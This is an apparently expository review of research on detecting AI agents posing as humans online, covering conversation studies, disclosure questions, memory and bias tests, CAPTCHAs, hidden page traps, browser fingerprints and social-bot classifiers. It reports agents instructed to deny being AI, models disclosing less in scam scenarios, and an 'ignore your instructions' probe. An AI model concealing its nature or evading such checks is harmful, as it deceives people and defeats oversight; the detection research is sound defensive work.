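In all these tests, the judge knew that at least some of the participants were AIs. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, studied people who did not know this. They recruited 786 participants through Prolific and told them they would work online with other participants. Each joined a group of three for a ten-minute text discussion to rank items for surviving in winter, debate a dilemma about a self-driving car, or invent a film plot.

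Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents under ordinary first names. The agents' instructions were to write casually and never reveal that they were AIs. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50 per cent chance of writing a message each time. The agents could therefore post without being addressed first, unlike the witnesses in Jones and Bergen's games.

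Afterwards, participants judged each teammate to be human or AI, or said they were not sure. The last column of the table gives each verdict's likelihood ratio, calculated from their answers.

| Verdict | 685 judgments of AI teammates | 887 judgments of human teammates | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 (31.7%) | 245 (27.6%) | 1.15 |
| Not sure | 110 (16.1%) | 147 (16.6%) | 0.97 |
| Human | 358 (52.3%) | 495 (55.8%) | 0.94 |

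Participants judged 31.7 per cent of the AIs and 27.6 per cent of the humans to be AI. Being judged an AI therefore multiplies the odds that a teammate is one by only about 1.15. On a platform where one account in 10,000 is an agent, the same judgement would raise the probability that an account is an agent from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,700.

Asking more people would hardly help. A verdict of "AI" raises the odds slightly, but most people who met an agent gave one of the other two answers, which lower them. On average, each verdict on an agent adds about 0.004 to the log odds, so the platform would need around 2,800 independent verdicts to add the required 11.4. It may need even more, because the difference between 31.7 and 27.6 per cent is small enough to be chance.

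The questionnaire itself raised the possibility of AI, so fewer participants may have suspected anything during the discussion.

Yan and colleagues go further and describe participants' ability as "uniformly poor", meaning that there was no minority of good judges. Their evidence for this is weaker, because participants made an average of two judgments each, too few to distinguish a skilled judge from a lucky one. The lack of any clear link between accuracy and knowledge of AI is weak evidence for the same reason, though it agrees with Jones and Bergen's finding.

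### Suspicion where there is no AI

People who are warned that AI may be present seem to become suspicious but have little ability to tell which participants are AI. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students discussed Thanksgiving in nine online threads over four days in November. Three threads had only human participants. In each of the other six, four AI agents posted under the same kind of display name as the students. All the students learned from the consent form that AI agents might take part.

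In the threads without AI, 61 per cent of the students who answered the questionnaire said yes when asked whether anyone in the discussion was an AI. In the threads with AI, 66 or 64 per cent said yes, depending on the type of agent. A "yes" was therefore only about 1.07 times as likely in threads with AI as in threads without.

This 61 per cent is not comparable with the 27.6 per cent of human teammates that Yan and colleagues' participants called AI, because a thread held about 24 students and anyone who doubted one comment out of dozens could answer yes. But the figure does show that a moderator could learn very little from members' reports that a forum "has bots", since nearly as many people would say so if it had none.

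One of the two types of agent mostly asked questions and used the first person in only 7 per cent of its comments. The other had personas drawn from real Reddit users and used the first person in 94 per cent, often to share personal experiences it could not have had. The students were about equally likely to suspect an AI in either case, so these personal stories apparently did not affect their suspicion. However, with only three threads of each type, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

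### What a classifier found in the same conversations

The participants in Yan and colleagues' study did badly at recognising AI teammates, even though the conversations contained plenty of evidence. Yan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to features of each teammate's messages, such as tone, variety of vocabulary and reply times, using some groups to fit the model and others to test it. The model's AUC was 0.983, while the participants' verdicts correspond to an AUC of about 0.52.

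In 149 groups of two humans and one AI, the teammate with the highest score was the AI 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Without the reply times, the figure was 96.6 per cent, so almost all the evidence was in the words.

Such a classifier would not necessarily find 95 per cent of the agents on a platform, because it only had to rank three candidates, exactly one of which was an AI. It was right whenever the AI scored highest, even if the humans in the group also had quite agent-like scores. A platform doesn't know how many agents it has, so it must set a threshold and flag every account above it. Among millions of people, some will score higher than nearly any agent.

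A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the scores of humans and agents follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.983 then puts the averages about three standard deviations apart. On those assumptions, the AI would have the highest score in about 97 per cent of groups of three, which is close to what Yan and colleagues found. Now apply the same classifier to 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to agents:

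- With a threshold halfway between the two averages, it catches about 930 agents and wrongly flags about 670,000 people.
- With a threshold strict enough for nine flags in ten to be right, it catches about 20 agents and misses the other 980.

The second result depends on the extreme ends of the curves, which may have a different shape in reality. The study's 149 groups contained only 298 humans, too few to check this.

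The classifier was also trained on agents with the same instructions and tasks as those it was tested on, whereas agents on a real platform have many different operators. GPTZero's 77 per cent is probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar agents, since Hager and colleagues did not train it on the transcripts it classified.

### Which cues people use and which carry information

People do worse than the classifier partly because they rely on the wrong cues. In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators most often cited linguistic style, such as a typo (27 per cent), and how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). Many could cite only a feeling. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. In Yan and colleagues' study, people who judged a teammate to be an AI tended to mention quick replies, repetition or a scripted manner.

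Yan and colleagues compared the features that influenced participants' verdicts with those that actually distinguished AIs from humans. When a teammate's wording was more conversational by one standard deviation, the odds that participants would call that teammate an AI fell by about a fifth. Yet in groups with two humans and one AI, the same increase multiplied the odds that the teammate was an AI by about 11, if other features stayed the same. That estimate is imprecise, but its direction is clear. The agents had instructions to sound casual, and they seem to have overdone it.

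People rarely mention the other informative features. The agents had a more positive tone, a somewhat more varied vocabulary and a smaller share of function words (such as "the", "of" and "but"). A program can easily count function words, but a person in the middle of a discussion is unlikely to notice slightly fewer of them.

Participants were more suspicious of teammates that replied quickly, but in the groups with one AI, speed did not reliably indicate which teammate was the AI. The researchers had designed their agents to reply at a human-like pace, and Jones and Bergen had also delayed their models' messages. These experiments therefore can't show how well speed would help identify an agent whose operator had not slowed it down.

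The informative features may also differ between agents. Hager and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies did no better than chance on Jones and Bergen's transcripts, where most of the AIs had different instructions from those in Yan and colleagues' study. A classifier that also used word order and context reached 78 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a stylistic cue therefore depends on the model and its instructions. Colloquial Finnish was evidence of an AI in Segersven and Henttonen's games, but it could easily be evidence of a human if the model had instructions to write formally.

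Cues based on what the other party says are not clearly more dependable. Segersven and Henttonen's judges did slightly better than chance when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test with rock climbers in which a model used climbing slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear. But in Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

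In Jones and Bergen's study, verdicts were more accurate when interrogators cited how directly a witness dealt with questions (for example, whether it kept asking questions back) or its ignorance of something they thought any AI should know. Ignorance is a weaker cue than it seems, because the models' persona included an instruction not to show much knowledge of the world.

People might improve with practice, since the classifier's main advantage was training on hundreds of teammates labelled as human or AI. Jones and Bergen's participants learned the answer after each game, but each played only four games as interrogator. In everyday life, people seldom find out whether they were right, so they can keep trusting a misleading cue.

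The interrogators who did best typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions. Few people did either. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these methods worked or whether the people who thought of them were better judges.

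## Asking and testing the other party

An observer who only reads incoming messages is limited to the evidence they happen to contain, but one who replies can ask a question that humans and agents are likely to answer very differently. On the imagined platform of 10 million accounts, an ordinary interaction with an agent might add 0.1 to the log odds, out of the 11.4 that the observer needs. If an account fails one short questionnaire built from psychologists' questions, that adds about 4.3, as much as 43 ordinary interactions.

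Asking questions also helped in the Turing tests, where Rathi and colleagues found that interrogators were more accurate than judges who only read the transcripts. How much it helps depends on the question. An observer can ask directly whether the other party is an AI, set a task that machines can do but people can't, or set one that machines fail.

### Asking outright

Most people who want to know whether they are talking to an AI don't ask. AISI's *RealityTest* (2026) gave 784 people from 49 countries imagined conversations, for example with customer service or a match on a dating site. It asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. They typed or spoke 3,152 replies in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French:

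- 31 per cent asked directly.
- 18 per cent asked about the other party's life, such as whether it was married.
- 11 per cent asked it to do something, such as join a video call.
- 3 per cent tried a known weakness of language models, for example by telling it to ignore its instructions and supply a pancake recipe.
- 37 per cent did not probe at all. Some had misunderstood the task, while others looked for confirmation elsewhere or ended the conversation.

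On dating sites people asked directly less often and set more tasks, probably because the question could offend a real match.

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The text models disclosed that they were AIs between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, and the speech models between 10 and 57 per cent. Only a plain admission counted as disclosure. Dodging the question and claiming to be human both counted as failures, so a model with a disclosure rate of 8 per cent didn't necessarily lie the other 92 per cent of the time.

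The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation in whether models disclosed that they were AI than the choice of model did (26 versus 18 per cent for text, and 37 versus 10 per cent for speech). An observer who gets an evasive answer may therefore learn more by rephrasing the question. Models also disclosed less often in scenarios such as scams, where the person most needs to know, even though their instructions did not mention disclosure.

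The operator's instructions strongly affect whether a model discloses that it is an AI. The researchers varied the instructions given to the three text models and three speech models that had disclosed most often. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of any answer other than an admission, assuming that no human claims to be an AI.

| Instructions to the model | Admitted being an AI | Likelihood ratio of any other answer |
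|---|---|---|
| No role | 75–91% | 0.09–0.25 |
| A role, with nothing about disclosure | 52–78% | 0.22–0.48 |
| A role, and "Never say you are AI" | 3–27% | 0.73–0.97 |

If the other party admits to being an AI, that is close to conclusive, since people rarely claim to be one except as a joke or, on a site like Moltbook, to pass as one. A denial is useful evidence of a human when operators let their models answer as they like, but it hardly changes the odds when operators tell their models not to admit being AIs.

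*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tested browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on a survey about drones that also asked respondents which AI tools they had used. Google's agent refused the survey all 90 times. The other two completed it 63 times and reported using AI in 61 of those. Some prompts included instructions to avoid detection, which mostly made the agents less likely to finish the standard survey.

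Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, gave nine agents an invented age and sex and told them to identify as human. The agents reported using AI in only about 20 of 360 surveys, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 16 of those. Perplexity's agent reported it in about three of 40 surveys, compared with 27 of 28 in Xu and Malkin's study. The surveys differed in other ways, but the instruction to identify as human is the most likely reason for the change.

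The direct question therefore mainly finds agents whose operators don't mind disclosure. It is still useful, because many delegated agents probably belong to such operators and asking takes almost no effort. Xu and Malkin recommend adding it to surveys for this reason.

### Tasks that people fail

A better question would work even if the agent is trying to pass as human. One approach is to test for an ability that people lack. Discover Magazine's *How To Identify An AI With A Single Question* describes an early version from 2023, with requests such as listing the capitals of all the US states or writing out the first 50 digits of pi. Few people can do either from memory. But an agent can avoid detection by saying it doesn't know, as most people would.

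*Are they human?*, a Princeton University paper by Schug and Lake (2026), uses the limits of human working memory, which are harder to imitate. Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind for a few seconds. Psychologists measure it with serial recall, in which a participant sees a list of items and then repeats them in order. Schug and Lake fitted cognitive models, which are mathematical descriptions of how human memory produces answers, to the results. This distinguished online participants from language models, even when the language models had specific instructions to imitate the limits of human memory.

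*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine language models on ten memory tasks. The people could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while every model could repeat 20, the longest list in the test. Telling the models to behave like human participants did not change their results on this task, and reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few of them imitate people.

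The test identifies people by their memory errors. This gives it an advantage over tests that depend on a machine's weakness, because a model with better memory is no more likely to pass. The agent has to deliberately make the kinds of mistakes people make. People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best and to swap neighbouring items, so an agent that gets random items wrong could reach a human score but with an unusual pattern of errors. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that leading models such as GPT-5.4 were better at simulating human memory than weaker ones.

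The advantage may not last. Wang and colleagues also built software that makes a model answer from four short notes instead of the full text. This brought the model's scores much closer to human ones, though its pattern of forgetting was not always human-like. They built the software to create realistic simulated users for testing AI products, and other developers with the same aim have a commercial reason to improve on it.

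Memory tests also need conditions that many observers can't provide. The items have to disappear before the participant answers, which is possible on a web page but not in an email. A person who writes the digits down will also look like a machine. Schug and Lake conclude that the method is viable for online behavioural research, where participants expect peculiar tasks and are paid to do them. A stranger who has written to ask about a paper may be less willing to take a memory test.

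*Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) describes a test of judgement instead of memory. It uses 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, the regular ways in which human judgement departs from logic or statistics. One describes two hospitals, with about 45 and 15 births a day, and asks which recorded more days when over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. The smaller one did, because small samples vary more, but many people answer that there was no difference. The test uses a classifier that learns from labelled examples which combinations of answers are typical of people, rather than marking answers as right or wrong.

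The classifier had an AUC of 0.993 on models that were not in its training data. When it caught 95 per cent of the AI respondents, it wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent of 914 people from Prolific. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 72, which gives the 4.3 mentioned at the start. With only the three most informative questions, the false positive rate was 1.9 per cent and the ratio was still 50.

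This is far stronger evidence than anyone's impression of a conversation. It was nearly as strong (an AUC of 0.983) against Westwood's survey-taking agent, but that was the only one of the 13 systems designed to impersonate people. All the human participants spoke English as a first language and had good records on Prolific, so other people might well answer differently. Anyone who has studied psychology may also recognise the questions.

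Even if the error rates held everywhere, the test alone could not identify rare agents. Among the accounts that failed it on the imagined platform, humans would outnumber agents by about 138 to 1.

### Tasks that machines fail

CAPTCHAs rely on the opposite difference. Computer scientists introduced them in the early 2000s to stop programs from opening accounts and posting spam. The name is short for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart", and a program both sets the puzzle and judges the answer. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) lists the common types: reading distorted letters, picking out pictures of a particular object, and solving simple logic puzzles such as fitting a missing piece. They worked because software was bad at interpreting images, but models that process images as well as text now have little trouble with the first two types.

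Puzzles that require several precise actions are harder for AI agents. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74 per cent and GPT-5.4 70 per cent, while the weakest model managed 9 per cent. Four models read text without error, but even Opus 4.6 succeeded only 56 per cent of the time when it had to click icons in a given order. Scores fell further when the test also checked whether the clicks and drags leading to the answer were plausible.

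*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares models directly with people. On the same 4,000 puzzles, two people scored 94.1 per cent and three commercial models scored between 49.4 and 69.2 per cent. The best model was about 5 times as likely as the people to fail a puzzle and 0.74 times as likely to pass one, so a pass is weak evidence of a human. Websites usually allow another attempt, and if the attempts are independent, that model would pass within two tries about 90 per cent of the time. All the models in these two studies have successors, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

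Designers have responded with new puzzles. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people solved 98.8 per cent of the puzzles, while the tested agents mostly failed. The agents often looked at the right part of the screen but took the wrong action, such as clicking "submit" instead of dragging something. Agent developers are already working to remove this kind of mistake because it also spoils ordinary tasks. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) hides a number against a background with the same texture and moves the two differently. People see the number easily because they perceive motion, whereas an agent that looks at one still screenshot sees only texture. This test depends on how current agents view a page, which could also change.

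### Tests with no visible puzzle

Many websites now run checks in the background instead of relying on puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, shows the visitor nothing and gives each session a score between 0 (probably a bot) and 1 (probably a human). Other websites set traps, such as an instruction in the page's code that a person can't see but a language model may read and follow.

Rilla and colleagues tried several such checks on their nine agents, with 40 runs each. reCAPTCHA v3 flagged two of the agents every time and three of them never. A service from the internet company Cloudflare flagged none. One hidden instruction always caught the five agents that ran on a particular open-source program and never caught the four commercial products. An invisible box that respondents were supposed to leave unticked caught every agent, in 3 to 100 per cent of runs depending on the agent.

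Checks like these can be very good at recognising one kind of agent and useless against another, so Rilla and colleagues recommend using several together. They also recommend including questions that require a written answer, because the agents differed from people more in their written answers than in their timing or ratings.

### A strange request on a video call

Video calls used to be a simple way to check that somebody was real, and about one in nine replies in *RealityTest* asked for a demonstration of this kind. AI products can now take part in video calls. Emma, a persona that Nuance Labs released in November 2026, converses with a moving face and a voice. According to Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), the timing of Emma's replies overlaps with that of human speakers 89 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the next closest system.

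In early December, a video spread online in which someone asked Emma, an AI avatar, to say the letter A 100 times. It hesitated, tried, and then produced distorted noises like screams and laughter (IBTimes UK, *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter*, 2026). In *A new way to detect AI bots is freaking people out*, Foley (2026) presents the request as a test for bots but asks how long it will work.

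This request probably won't work for long. The failure occurred in one product, and its maker has a strong reason to fix it now that the video is famous. Emma is also openly an AI, so nobody has shown that the request exposes an avatar posing as a person. The false positive rate is unclear too, since a human who gets this request from a stranger may laugh, give up after ten or hang up. Asking for something unusual may work for longer as a general approach than any particular request, because developers can't prepare for every possibility. But an observer who invents a new request has no data on how people and agents respond to it.

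### When nobody answers

All these tests work only if the other party cooperates. In Turing's game the machine has to reply, and a survey agent has to answer the questions to get paid. An agent that has written to a stranger is under no such pressure and can choose not to answer.

Suppose that people who receive unexpected messages reply with a challenge, and that 60 per cent of human senders and 70 per cent of agents ignore it. These figures are invented, but many humans may ignore a challenge because they are busy, lose interest, or take it for an insult or a scam. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 70/60, or about 1.17. If one sender in 100 is an agent, silence raises the probability that this one is from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If one in 10,000 is, the probability rises from 0.01 per cent to about 0.012 per cent.

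A test also catches fewer agents when some of them don't answer. Dgani and colleagues' questionnaire catches 95 per cent of the agents that take it, so if only 30 per cent of agents took it, it would catch 28.5 per cent of them overall. The figure would be lower if the agents that answered were better at passing than the others, and an agent that answered only when it was going to pass would never be caught.

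Silence does not show that an agent is hiding anything, either. Yue's agent never read the philosopher Shevlin's reply because of a technical problem. Google's browser agent refused Xu and Malkin's survey because the consent form required authentic human answers, which is honest behaviour. But a researcher running the survey would see only an unfinished form, like those that bored people leave.

How strongly a refusal suggests an AI agent depends mostly on how often humans refuse in the same situation. In one of Dgani and colleagues' questions, respondents had to choose whether a university should cut teachers' salaries or raise tuition fees. Gemini 3.6 Flash discussed the dilemma instead of choosing in 90 per cent of its first attempts. Of the 1,000 people recruited, only 13 left the survey blank or incomplete. Even if all 13 count as refusals, a refusal would be about 70 times as likely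 from that model as from a person. Dgani and colleagues repeated the question until the model chose, because they thought its refusals would make detection too easy. Failing to answer is strong evidence here because the people had agreed to answer and were being paid.

### Making an answer compulsory

A challenge works much better when the other party can't get what it wants without answering. If a platform requires every new member to pass a test before posting, it doesn't have to work out what silence means, because an account that doesn't answer can't post. CAPTCHAs helped stop Tenner, the agent that wrote to Schneier, in this way.

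An individual can sometimes do the same, since a sender who makes first contact usually wants something. A bookkeeper who is emailed a request to change a client's bank details can refuse until the client has phoned on a known number. This protects the money whether the email came from the client, the client's agent or a thief, and an honest client who uses an agent can still make the call.

The owner of a delegated agent can pass a compulsory test and then hand the account to the agent, so a pass at sign-up is little evidence about who writes the posts a month later. The platform could repeat the test at unpredictable times, but this would take more of everyone else's time. Giving a one-minute test just once to 10 million people takes about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. Proofs of personhood are meant to avoid this by letting people prove once that they are human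 and reuse the proof.

Tests also burden some users more than others. A one-minute test is a minor inconvenience to someone who posts every day, but it may deter someone who wants to ask a single question. Background scoring can be worse for occasional users if it relies on past activity, because they have little of it.

Tests that only annoy most people can be impossible for disabled people. A blind person can't pick out pictures, and someone with a tremor may be unable to drag a puzzle piece into place. A check for natural pointer movements may flag a person who navigates by keyboard. Hidden traps can catch people who use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, if it also reads the hidden text. A person who has to write everything down could score too well on a memory test to pass as human.

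The two people in *CaptchaArena* failed 5.9 per cent of the puzzles. If everyone on the imagined platform failed at the same rate, about 590,000 would fail on their first attempt, and people with poor sight or unsteady hands would probably fail more often. Some of them may have set up an agent because websites are hard for them to use, and a test that blocks agents would also exclude these users.

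## Traces in browsers, text and account histories

Some observers can look for an agent without asking it to do anything or taking up the user's time. A website can record how a visitor's browser is set up and how the visitor types. A platform can examine an account's posts and, if it can see enough accounts, compare the accounts with each other.

### Seven browsing agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared people with seven AI agents that operate a web browser. The researchers built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. They gave each visitor a separate copy at a random address, so they knew who or what had produced every recording.

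Five of the agents were commercial products: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided equally among the three tasks. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own devices. That should give 504 sessions, but the researchers report 546 without explaining the difference.

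FP-Agent recorded two kinds of evidence. A browser fingerprint is the set of technical details that a browser reveals to a website, such as screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern of typing, scrolling, pointer movement or timing that identifies a type of user. The researchers trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, on 80 per cent of the sessions and tested it on the rest. It sorted visitors into eight classes, one for each of the seven agents and one for humans.

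They scored the classifier with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate ÷ (precision + hit rate)

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. The lower of precision and recall affects the score more, so a classifier can't do well by flagging everyone. If 1 per cent of accounts belong to agents, flagging every account catches every agent but gives an F1 of only 0.02.

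| Features | F1 on the same three tasks | F1 on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93–0.97 |

The behaviour score of 0.999 is what a single mistake in about 1,500 test sessions would produce.

The lower browser score comes from confusing agents with each other, not with people. Atlas, Claude and Browser Use ran on the same computers and sometimes had identical fingerprints. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own devices. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria warn against assuming that such overlap never happens in practice. It is very likely if a delegated agent works inside its owner's browser, because most of the details in a fingerprint describe the owner's computer.

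### How the agents typed, scrolled and pointed

Behaviour separated people from agents much more clearly. The students' average gap between keystrokes was more than ten times as long as that of any agent that typed, and their gaps varied far more. Several agents normally pasted their text or filled in the whole field at once. Agents scrolled in jumps, while most students scrolled for longer and less uniformly. The students' pointers travelled across the screen, whereas the agents' pointers appeared where they were about to click.

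Some measures were less clear-cut. ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students' average. Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as people, but apparently to clear or rewrite whole fields rather than correct typos.

Using behaviour alone, the classifier needed roughly three minutes to collect enough evidence for its score to level off, and most of the agents had usually finished their task by then. Adding the browser features cut that time to about one minute.

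### Traces of automation

These patterns come mainly from the software that operates the browser, not from the language model's reasoning. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) examined 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled the Chrome browser through Playwright, a common automation program. Two simple measures of pointer and click activity were enough to detect every agent. The researchers had expected agents to pause while the model worked out what to do and then act in a burst, but the features they designed to detect this rhythm proved unnecessary.

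Choudhary and colleagues also tested how well detectors built for older bots identify agents. They trained four classifiers to distinguish humans from ordinary bots, then gave them the agent sessions. Three of the four classified between 30 and 39 per cent of those sessions as human. When the researchers added a third class for agents and trained the classifiers on examples of it, the classifiers made no errors on agents in any of 30 runs. The researchers attribute the improvement to the extra class. The examples probably mattered at least as much, since the researchers acknowledge that a two-class detector trained on agents labelled as bots would also catch agents.

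The study can't show that the traces are specific to AI. A company that tests its own website with a Playwright script might well leave the same ones, and the study simulated its ordinary bots instead of recording real ones. The human and agent data are also poorly matched, because the people solved CAPTCHAs while the agents filled in forms and read web pages. Removing the features most closely tied to the task didn't affect the detection of agents, which is reassuring, but the two sets of recordings still came from different sources. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria avoided this problem by giving people and agents the same tasks on the same website.

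### How far the session results go

Only about 110 of FP-Agent's test sessions were human. The classifier that used both kinds of feature classified them all correctly, but by the rule of three its false positive rate could still be as high as 2.7 per cent. On the imagined platform of 10 million accounts, a rate that high would mean wrongly flagging about 270,000 people.

Even this limit is too optimistic, because it is calculated as if the 110 sessions came from 110 different people. The 56 students contributed nine or ten sessions each, and the researchers do not mention keeping each student's sessions together when they divided the data. If they divided the sessions at random, almost every student appeared in both the training and the test data. The classifier could then have scored well partly by recognising people and devices from the training data. The students had 57 browser fingerprints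 between them, about one each, which would have made this easy. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check this by testing the classifier on students left out of the training data.

The classifier's F1 fell to 0.63 on unfamiliar tasks when it used only behaviour, which is another reason for caution. That score could mean that it wrongly flagged many people, or only that it mistook one agent for another. Adding browser features kept the score high, but the agents used much the same computers for all three tasks, so those features may have helped the classifier recognise the researchers' equipment.

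FP-Agent also has only eight classes, so it would assign an unfamiliar agent to whichever class the agent most resembled, which might be the human one. Muse and Dots, for example, both came out after the study. People outside the study may also differ from those in it, since someone on a phone has no pointer to move and a password manager fills in a field as abruptly as some agents do.

The agents were unmodified, and the researchers found no sign that they were trying to look human. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria expect future agents to behave more like people, which would weaken the evidence from typing, scrolling and pointer movement. It is also unclear how well such methods work outside the laboratory. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of web-bot detection, found no documented test of pointer or keystroke methods on genuine bot traffic. FP-Agent doesn't fill that gap because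 it used a specially built website.

The researchers tested seven agents against Cloudflare's free bot protection, which websites already use, with both of its AI-bot controls switched on. It fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identifies itself.

FP-Agent detected all seven, but the comparison is uneven because it had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of those agents, and blocking people would not have driven away any customers. The experiment did not test Cloudflare's paid products, but it shows that a website relying on the free version in spring 2026 would have let most of these agents through.

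### A short history of social-bot detection

A platform can examine an account's whole history, not just one session. Researchers have done this for years to find social bots, automated accounts that imitate ordinary members of a social network. According to *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), early detectors applied fixed rules to an account's age, followers and rate of posting; later ones learned from labelled examples, then added the text of posts and the network of who follows whom. Most of this work concerns Twitter (now X) and posts in English, according to the review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025).

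Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, note that the public bot-detection tool Botometer reportedly handled hundreds of thousands of queries a day. Other researchers relied on such tools to study elections and misinformation. The number of bots also became an issue in Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The company estimated that bots made up under 5 per cent of the users it could earn money from, but Musk thought there were many more.

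Detectors often scored almost perfectly on the standard datasets, but Hays and colleagues found that much simpler methods did almost as well. On a popular dataset from 2017, a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the account had used the word "earthquake", classified 98 per cent of accounts correctly. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so they had all tweeted about earthquakes. On another dataset, checking whether an account was verified gave 82 per cent accuracy, compared with about 87 per cent for the best published method. The people who assembled that dataset had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

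A detector that learns such shortcuts is of little use on other datasets. Hays and colleagues trained classifiers on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each dataset. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans correctly passed. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The classifiers scored between 52 and 62 per cent in seven of the ten tests. They did better in the other three, where the test data overlapped with the training data or had been collected in a similar way.

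*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that studies using Botometer had measured only its false positives. This is quite possible where bots are rare, because nearly all of a detector's flags can then be wrong. The paper also says that its authors had not yet seen a credible example of a malicious social bot. Doubt that such bots exist is harder to maintain now, because the Fox8-23 dataset contains 1,140 real accounts that its compilers identified as bots driven by language models.

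In most of the older benchmark datasets, people decided which accounts were bots, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to suspect accounts whose opinions they dislike. If people can barely tell an AI teammate from a human one after ten minutes of conversation, their labels are a weak basis for training a detector of today's AI agents.

### How TRACE-Bot combines text and behaviour

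Wang, Lin and colleagues designed TRACE-Bot for bots driven by language models. It examines each account in two ways and then combines the results.

The first part uses GPT-2, an early language model, to convert the text in the account's profile, such as its name and description, into numbers that represent the text's style and meaning.

The second part, which deals with behaviour, takes figures from the profile, such as the number of followers. It also writes the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and compresses the string with ordinary file-compression software. A repetitive history such as OROROROR shrinks more than an irregular one, so the compressed size indicates how regular the account is. Finally, it runs two detectors of AI-written text on every post and records the average, spread and extremes of the scores, and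 the share of posts that score above a threshold.

A small neural network combines both parts and classifies the account. It correctly classified 98.46 per cent of the test accounts from Fox8-23, which has equal numbers of bots and humans, and 97.50 per cent of those from BotSim-24, which has 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 humans.

The Fox8-23 figures mean that TRACE-Bot misclassified seven of 456 accounts, including four humans it wrongly flagged. That gives a false positive rate of about 1.8 per cent and a likelihood ratio of about 56. If these rates held on the imagined platform, TRACE-Bot would flag about 175,000 people along with nearly all of the 1,000 agents.

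The researchers also tried each source of information by itself, which casts doubt on how much the combination adds:

| Information used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile alone | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Sequence of posts, reposts and replies alone | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores alone | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Profile data alone did as well as the full TRACE-Bot system on one dataset and better on the other. Fox8-23 may be another easy benchmark, because its bots are from 2023 while its human accounts come from four datasets compiled between 2017 and 2019. TRACE-Bot's profile data includes the date each account was created, so a classifier could score well by learning which accounts were old, though the results don't show whether it did.

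The AI-text scores are the most direct evidence that a language model is at work, but they were fairly weak. On Fox8-23 they flagged about 90 per cent of bots and 25 per cent of humans, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. GPTZero had a similar ratio, about 3.4, when given one side of a single conversation. The Fox8-23 accounts averaged about 160 posts each, but the extra posts seem to have added little, probably because an account's posts tend to share a style.

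Even a perfect detector of AI text could not reliably separate agents from humans on a real platform, because many people use chatbots to help them write. If the human posts in Fox8-23 are as old as the datasets they came from, their writers had no chatbots to use, so the false positive rate would probably be higher today.

### Detectors on unfamiliar accounts

A better way to judge a detector is to test it on accounts from a source absent from its training data. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on two newer ones. On the language-model bots, four conventional classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.23 to 0.36 across the two classes, which is worse than random guessing.

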